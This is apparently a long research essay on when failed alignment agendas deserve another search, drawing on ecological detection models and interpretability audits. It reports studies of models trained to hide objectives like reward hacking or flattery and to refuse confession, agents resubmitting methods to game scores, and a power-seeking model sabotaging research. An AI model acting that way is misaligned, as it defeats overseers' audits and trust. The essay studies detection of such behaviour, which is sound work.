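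Some of interpretability's successes have little to do with alignment. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the complaint that the field hasn't produced major innovations by listing cases where it led to better image classifiers and language model designs. These cases show that researchers can learn useful things from a network's internals. But better performance doesn't help anyone check a model's goals, and a safety funder might even see it as a drawback.

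Another approach still aims for complete understanding, but by an AI assistant rather than a person. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from December 2025, proposes training the assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers people's questions from that list alone. With enough data, the assistant might come to understand the model completely, so no person would need to understand the whole network. Researchers can check many of the answers against the model's behaviour, but they would still have to trust the assistant on questions they couldn't check, which could include whether the model is hiding a dangerous goal.

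The SAE results have left researchers with two different ideas about what to try next. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), an Oxford plan for automating interpretability research, says the limits of SAEs may mean that researchers need a new way of dividing up a network's internal activity. Alternatively, they could query and edit models in ordinary language. The first approach would still seek a complete account of the network's computations, using a better method, whereas querying a model could be useful without ever producing one.

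## Tests of whether a search could have succeeded

People who argue about a stalled agenda usually have to guess how likely its researchers were to find a solution if one existed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey for an animal that is easy to miss, but they can estimate their chance of detecting it from the survey itself. That estimate requires some successes, which alignment doesn't have. Alignment researchers can sometimes get them by testing a method on problems where they know there is something to find.

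### What ecologists learn from repeated visits

A volunteer who hears no toads at a pond can't tell whether it has none or whether they were quiet that evening. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, deal with this by using several visits to each site. Let p be the probability that a pond has toads, and d the chance that a single visit detects them if it does. If volunteers visit a pond five times and hear toads only on the second and fourth visits, the pond must have toads. The probability of that record is

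p × (1 − d) × d × (1 − d) × d × (1 − d)

If they hear nothing on all five visits, either the pond has toads and every visit missed them, or it has none:

p(1 − d)⁵ + (1 − p)

This is the chance of a failed search in the search model, with the five visits counted as one search. To estimate p and d, ecologists find the values that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the ponds' records.

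Suppose volunteers visit 100 ponds twice. They hear toads on both visits at 20 ponds, only on the first visit at 20, only on the second at 20, and on neither at 40. They heard toads again at 20 of the 40 ponds where they heard them on the first visit, so d, the chance of hearing toads on one visit to a pond that has them, is about 0.5. Two visits therefore miss the toads at about a quarter of the ponds that have them. The 60 ponds where volunteers heard toads are the other three quarters, so about 80 ponds have toads. That means toads probably live in about half of the 40 ponds where volunteers heard none.

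MacKenzie and colleagues applied the method to records from 29 wetlands in Maryland. Volunteers had heard American toads at 34% of the sites, but the estimated share with toads was 49%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. For a frog called the spring peeper, the estimate was 85%, barely above the 83% of sites where volunteers had heard it.

The method fails if no toads are detected at any pond. Toads might live at 90% of ponds, with a 1% chance that a whole season of visits to an occupied pond detects them, or at 1% of ponds, with a 90% chance. Either way, each pond has a 0.991 chance of yielding no detections, so the two cases can't be told apart, however many ponds are surveyed without a detection. Even with some detections, MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when the chance of detection is below about 0.15 per visit and there are fewer than seven visits, because it is then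 hard to tell absence from missed presence using the model.

An alignment agenda that has found nothing is like a frog survey that has heard no calls at any pond. MacKenzie and colleagues suggest saving effort in large surveys by visiting some sites repeatedly, estimating the detection probability there, and applying it to sites visited only once. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by measuring how often a method works on networks where they know the answer, though those networks may be easier than the ones they care about.

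### Planted targets

A planted target is a known answer that someone puts in place to see whether a search method finds it, like the oil drum sunk to test a sonar. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model they had trained to hide an objective involving reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams that didn't know the objective then audited the model, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

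Three successes in four attempts don't narrow the detection probability much. If every value was equally likely beforehand, as in Laplace's rule, there is a 90% chance that it lies between about 0.34 and 0.92. All four teams also audited the same model, so the result can't show how much the probability would differ for another model.

The way researchers plant a target can make it easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues took the idea of training a model on documents that describe its hidden behaviour from the 2025 audit. Earlier work had found that simple interpretability techniques could recover the training material of some models made this way. To see how much the planting method matters, they made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations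 demonstrating it, then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method.

An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 51.3% of the time on average on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

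These figures could replace a guess about d. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour, and someone checks the agent's ten guesses and finds none is right. That chance falls to 0.33 if the first success rate applies, but only to 0.44 if the second does. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best resembles future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds.

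Their results also separate the value of a tool from the skill of the agent using it. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. SAEs added little overall, although in one set of audits they raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Another model had been trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent had the relevant evidence and didn't recognise it, so a better SAE might not have helped.

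Researchers should also check that the target of the search is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models by criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed. If a tool fails on one of the other 6, the behaviour may have been too weak to find.

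Planted features give a more direct test of SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four kinds accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features.

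This result is clear evidence that the method is weak, because the features were there by construction. The test was also easier for SAEs in one respect, since the activations were sums of a few separate features, which may not be true of a language model. The failure on rare features is especially worrying for anyone hoping to find a dangerous goal, since such a goal might affect few of a model's responses.

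### When the planted target is easier than the real one

A method that finds planted targets may still fail on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with unexpected behaviours that models showed on realistic prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

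The researchers collected many such experiments and asked AI predictors whether a change to a prompt would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: SAEs, NLAs, or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). None of the tools improved the predictions, although the researchers chose them because they had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour. The overall result was the same for predictors from three AI companies.

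Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to audit because the training leaves unusual content in the activations. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. The tools often described both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

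Some of the gap between the two kinds of test may also come from the task, since an auditor looks for an unknown behaviour, while the predictor has to judge what causes a known one. The failure may mean that the activations don't contain the causal connection, in which case researchers would have to study the network's parameters or circuits. Or the activations may contain the connection and the tools may fail to recover it. A tool that recovered it from the same activations would show that the earlier tools were weak.

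Suppose a method finds 90% of planted targets and is equally likely to find 90% or only 10% of natural ones. If it finds nothing in a real model, the probability that the model contains a natural target should fall from a prior of 0.5 to 0.33. Someone who assumed the 90% rate applied to natural targets would lower it to 0.09 and be far too confident that the model had none.

When a search misses a planted target, it shows that the method, or the people using it, can fail even though the target is present. If researchers find many kinds of planted targets, including ones designed to be hard to find, and then find nothing in an ordinary model, that is evidence that the target is absent. The evidence is stronger the more closely the planted targets resemble the real one.

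### Networks small enough to solve completely

Ambitious reverse-engineering aims for a complete explanation of a network, and nobody can plant one in a large language model. Researchers can instead study networks so small that a complete explanation should be possible. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Each performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

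ARC makes "full understanding" more precise by asking whether an explanation can predict a network's accuracy. Researchers must estimate the accuracy by reasoning from the network's parameters, without running it on examples. One test is whether the estimate is as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computing. A stricter test adds the surprise in the explanation, measured in bits, to the surprise that remains in the network's accuracy. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

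The table shows how far its researchers had got with three networks trained to find the second-largest number.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Network's accuracy | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the smallest network, the researchers derived an error rate from the parameters that was very close to the measured rate. The explanation contained about 40 bits of surprise, which they thought plausibly matched the optimization behind the network. In the largest network, they worked out roughly what several of the 16 internal neurons compute. One keeps track of the largest number seen up to the step before last. They used what they had learned to build by hand a network that reaches 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in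 their own version, or use their partial account to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, so they hadn't fully explained how it does the task.

The 432-parameter network's parameters completely describe what it does, but whether it also has a short explanation is an open question. If a new method passed ARC's test on this network, that would show that the earlier failure was due to the method used. ARC wants such a method to work on average across many versions of the network, since an estimate for one network could be right by luck. If many different methods kept failing on networks this small, that would suggest that no short explanation exists, and a proof could confirm it. So far the failure is weak evidence for either conclusion, because ARC thinks ambitious researchers have put too little work into slightly complex networks.

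Success on small networks can also be misleading. The researchers explained the smallest network mostly by checking each region of its behaviour separately. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this success is almost no evidence that the approach would work on a large model.

It is also hard to draw conclusions about large networks from failure on a small one. ARC argues that language models can easily do these tasks, so fully understanding the small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This seems right about general methods, but a large model might do the same task in a cleaner way. A network with only 16 neurons may have to use each one for several purposes, while a larger network has room to use separate neurons for each purpose.

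### Negative controls

Planted targets and small networks mostly test whether a method misses things, while a negative control tests whether it reports something that isn't there. MacKenzie and colleagues assume that such false detections never happen, and Miller (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, notes that ecologists had paid less attention to them than to missed detections. False detections matter because they accumulate over repeated visits. If volunteers mistake another species for a toad on one visit in ten, after five visits they will have recorded toads at about 41% of the ponds that have none.

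Interpretability researchers can use a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing, as a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on ordinary language models and on copies with randomised parameters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). They scored the latents with a common automated method, in which a language model describes what a latent responds to and a second prompt tests whether that description predicts where the latent is active. In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

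High scores of this kind are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. Suppose SAEs score high 90% of the time when they have found learned features and 80% of the time when they haven't. A high score then raises the probability that an SAE has found learned features from 50% to only 53%. Many of the successes that encouraged people to work on SAEs may be similarly weak evidence.

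But the SAEs did find different things in the two kinds of network. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks they tended to keep responding to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are inadequate, but they say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the control by keeping the trained network and making the SAE partly random. In one version they fixed every latent's pattern at its random starting value, and in another they let the patterns change slightly. With one type of SAE, the version with slight changes scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary version. With another type, it accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary version and 58% for the version with fixed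 patterns.

The partly random SAE is a weaker control than it sounds, because its patterns could have learned a fair amount. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Within that limit, a pattern that started at a right angle to a feature could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. SAEs with completely fixed patterns are a better control, and ordinary SAEs clearly beat them on reconstruction, though not always on detecting simple concepts.

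Even a random network may contain some structure. Heap and colleagues point out that language is itself sparse, since most words and topics appear rarely, and that a random network may preserve or even strengthen this sparsity. In that case, the interpretable latents an SAE finds in a random network could reflect real structure in the text without being evidence that the network learned anything.

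A failed negative control, in which the method reports the target in a random network, suggests that the method is weak, or at least that its results are scored poorly. Passing the control doesn't show that the target is missing from the trained network. To show that, the method must also find planted targets reliably and find nothing in the trained network.

### What could test agent foundations

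Researchers in agent foundations can't test a search by planting a known answer and checking whether the search finds it, because they would already need a correct theory of agency. At least three substitute tests exist, but all are weaker.

Researchers could test a search method by using it to recover known results. For example, they could give a team a problem that another field has solved, provided nobody on the team has seen the answer. If the team fails, the method is weak, since the answer exists. Researchers could also check whether a new theory contains an established one as a special case. A theory of agents that are part of their world, for example, should agree with ordinary probability theory when an agent is separate enough from its surroundings for the standard assumptions to hold.

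Success is harder to interpret because people who know the answer can steer towards it without meaning to, and because solved problems are easier on average than unsolved ones. Suppose a field starts with 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and solves 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If a new team has the same chances on each kind, it will recover about 72% of the field's known results but solve only about 23% of the remaining problems. A test on known results would therefore overstate the team's detection probability on the remaining problems by a factor of about three.

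Independent groups could also work on the same questions and compare their results, much as ecologists compare visits to the same pond. If two groups each find ten results and five are the same, each group has found half of the other's results. That suggests there are about 20 findable results, of which 15 are known. If the results barely overlap, either the groups' methods detect little or there are many more results to find.

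MIRI's secrecy could have produced such a test by accident. Each time outsiders rediscovered a private result, that would be evidence that the result didn't just reflect one group's habits. But nobody outside MIRI has the list of private results needed to count the rediscoveries.

Agreement between groups is misleading when they share assumptions, as the physicists who believed in the ether did. People can also use the overlap between the groups' results only to estimate how many results similar groups could find, which leaves out any solution that needs ideas neither group has.

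Researchers could predict intermediate results. From 2015 to 2017, MIRI predicted how much progress it would make in each area and then scored itself. It would be more useful to name a theorem and estimate how likely the team is to prove it if the agenda is sound, and how likely if it isn't. Suppose those chances are 0.8 and 0.3, and the prior probability that the agenda is sound is 0.3. Proving the theorem would raise that probability to 0.53, and failing to prove it would lower it to 0.11.

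In mathematics, unlike in a search of the sea floor, people can sometimes prove that what they are looking for doesn't exist. If the team disproves the predicted theorem, the target doesn't exist as they defined it. The disproof wouldn't cover other definitions, so ruling out a formula for corrigibility wouldn't rule out corrigible systems. If the team can neither prove nor disprove the theorem, their method may just be too weak.

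The main danger with milestones is that a team will choose ones it would reach even if the agenda were wrong. The probability of reaching a milestone if the agenda is right may then be much closer to the probability if it is wrong than the team believes. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, reaching the milestone raises the probability that the agenda is right from 0.3 to only 0.33. Someone outside the team could choose the milestones and estimate both figures beforehand, but they would need to know the subject well enough to tell which theorems the team would prove even if the agenda were wrong.

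## When better tools justify searching again

If a test shows that a method was weak, the agenda may deserve another search once somebody has a better one, even without new evidence that the target exists.

In the earlier example of a method whose strength nobody knew, the failed search left a 0.30 chance that a solution exists and the method is weak, and a 0.03 chance that one exists and the method is strong. The weak method had a detection probability of 0.1 and the strong one 0.9, so repeating the search would succeed with probability 0.06. Now suppose a new tool raises the weak method's detection probability to 0.6 and leaves the strong one's unchanged. The chance that the next search succeeds is

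0.03 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.21

The original search began with a 0.25 chance of success, and the tool restores most of the chance lost when that search failed. The probability that a solution exists stays at 0.33 when the tool arrives.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the chance that the first search missed something. If researchers had instead used a method they knew would find 90% of solutions, finding nothing would have lowered the chance that a solution exists from 0.5 to 0.09. Repeating that search would succeed with probability 0.08, and a perfect tool would raise this only to 0.09.

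Another failure would also be more informative with the better tool. It would lower the probability that a solution exists from 0.33 to 0.16, whereas another failure with the old tool would lower it only to 0.29.

The 0.6 estimate needs its own evidence, because people who build a tool tend to be optimistic about it. The Flight 447 team assumed the same of sensor manufacturers. If there is an even chance that the tool does nothing for this problem, the next search's probability of success falls from 0.21 to 0.135.

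A tool can also make it easier to do more of the same kind of work without making that work any better. Suppose 1,000 researcher-years have failed, and AI systems can do the equivalent of another 10,000 independent researcher-years. With the earlier settings, including an initial 0.5 chance that no solution exists, their chance of success would be 15% if the difficulty is log-uniform and 7.5% if the success rate is unknown. If the success rate is known to be 0.01 per researcher-year, the chance is only 0.005%, because the first 1,000 researcher-years would almost certainly have found any solution.

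### Mathematical problems that had stayed open

AI systems that do research are now the most important example of such a tool. Mathematics gives the clearest evidence about them, because nearly every precise conjecture has a proof or a disproof (the exceptions are statements that the standard axioms can't settle). As with a wreck, there is almost certainly something to find, so when someone solves an old problem, the earlier attempts must have failed because the search was inadequate.

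Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of them, picked 68 still open in August 2026 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

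Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other problems, about three attempts each. If Astra had a one in three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row 30% of the time, so most of the 56 were probably well beyond its ability at that budget.

But those failures were a poor guide to what the next system could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Astra had failed at least once on each of the 12 newly solved problems. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI, which had used a newer, unreleased model.

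Some of the solved problems had stayed open because they received little attention. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved earlier were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Other problems had already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about.

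Bloom chose the 68 partly to avoid such cases, and most had received a lot of attention. Mistaken expectations may have helped keep some of them unsolved. Two of Astra's five results contradicted what Erdős expected. One of these problems asks whether a network that is very close to being two-colourable can still need infinitely many colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that it could, but Astra showed that three colours are always enough if the network is close enough. Mathematicians who trusted their guess would have been looking for an example that doesn't exist. The argument is elementary, and Astra found a disproof in all six of its attempts, once for $47.

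On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 results, or about 6% of the problems posed. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

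The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This suggests many of the problems needed a different search rather than a much longer one. But it's hard to know how much people had already tried to solve them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions. If so, nobody had searched for those answers before. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can tell which kinds of problem remain out of reach.

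The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reports finding no errors in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

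People had wondered about the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but they had searched less than that figure suggests. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that many experts spent little time working on it directly because they saw no clear path to a solution. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction and Claude developed many of the arguments.

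These results make it more plausible that a long failure reflects the searchers' limits. They also show that an improvement from 0.1 to 0.6 would be very large. People and AI systems had solved a quarter of Bloom's problems by the end of October. If a tool raised the weak method's detection probability to only 0.25, the next search in the example would succeed with probability 0.105. None of this makes it more likely that alignment has a solution, since mathematicians could take for granted that their questions had answers.

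### Automated alignment researchers

The closest comparable test in alignment comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports what happened when AI agents tried to correct ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user.

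For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the published research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and started again. The score measured how much of the gap the method closed between the original model's performance and perfect performance. A method failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers withheld one benchmark for each fault from the agents to check whether improvements carried over to it.

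The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. The top-scoring method beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could try again about 150 times, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. If every idea had a 1% chance of working well, the chance of at least one success would be 78% with 150 tries and only 7% with seven. The best of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct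 comparison.

They also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, so the agents didn't seem to need a person to choose their starting point. Human ideas may still have helped, since every run began with a review of earlier research. When the team removed that review from a single run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29% to 21%.

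The agents' work was also less varied than one might expect from the number of attempts. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic training approach, taken from a 2023 paper. Variety didn't seem to matter for the scores here, but it would matter in a search where the dominant approach was the mistake. In that case, running more copies of such an agent would add little independent effort.

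Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that researchers can measure with benchmarks or automated audits. These measurements only approximate how a model would behave in use, and the team didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The methods may also have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Stronger researchers with more time and resources might have had better ideas. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods are among the reported results, but the team notes that its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

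This is good evidence that some alignment research now takes far fewer resources. It is weaker evidence for reviving a failed agenda, because no one had spent years looking for ways to reduce these faults without finding any. The agents also have no score to improve if a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

### When nobody can score the answer

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, explains in a 2025 essay why this limit may be serious. He thinks research is easiest to automate when a single number can measure progress. Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge, but experiments and formal proofs still help people agree. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, without ever seeing the answer. His examples include philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where people still disagree after long debate.

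Much empirical alignment work resembles ordinary science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. But he counts theories of agency, formal definitions of alignment concepts and overall safety arguments as largely conceptual work, which makes up most of agent foundations.

Detection probability (d) is the chance of reaching a solution (r) times the chance of recognising it (c), so a tool's value depends on which of the two limited the earlier search. Suppose the weak method's d of 0.1 came from r = 0.1 and c = 1. A tool that raised r to 0.6 would give the next search its 0.21 chance of success. But if r was 0.5 and c was 0.2, a tool that raised r to 1 would raise d only to 0.2, and the next search would succeed with probability 0.09.

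Extra proposals can also overwhelm the people who judge them. If there were 10,000 proposals and one in a hundred was correct, the reviewers described earlier would accept 80 correct proposals and 990 incorrect ones, which someone would still have to tell apart.

Even in mathematics, a formal check doesn't settle every question about a proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a Cambridge-led study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The team found that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, though its leader thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that nobody yet fully understood Alpöge's proof. A mathematician can accept a theorem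 whose proof nobody fully understands, but MIRI wanted concepts that AI developers could understand and use, so a correct but unreadable proof might do little for its aim.

Choosing what to prove is also difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and finding the right question is often harder. Agent foundations research was largely an attempt to find the right questions.

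### Which searches to reopen

AI systems that can do research are therefore a strong reason to reopen searches in which people tried few ideas and can check an answer easily. The search for explanations of ARC's small networks is a good candidate. An AI system could try thousands of explanations of the 432-parameter network, and ARC already has a test that can score each one. The search for new ways of dividing up a network's activity is also a good candidate, if researchers test them on planted features and on natural behaviours.

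In agent foundations, the tools could help most with conjectures that people have already stated precisely. If a team names a theorem that its theory needs, an AI system might prove or disprove it within days, so the milestone tests described earlier would take much less effort. Judging whether a proposed definition of agency captures what matters for a real system would be much harder. There is little reason to expect many more definitions to help unless people also get better at judging them.

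Carlsmith thinks automated empirical work could eventually help with that. AI systems could run many experiments to test ways of judging research, such as debates between AIs, and to test whether models that are honest where people can check them stay honest elsewhere. He warns that a model secretly seeking power could sabotage this work, and that it is unclear how far such methods will go. But they are aimed at the chance of recognising a solution, which is the right quantity to improve. In the example with r = 0.5 and c = 0.2, raising it to 0.8 would give the next search a 0.15 chance of success, compared with 0.09 for the tool that only helped researchers reach a solution.
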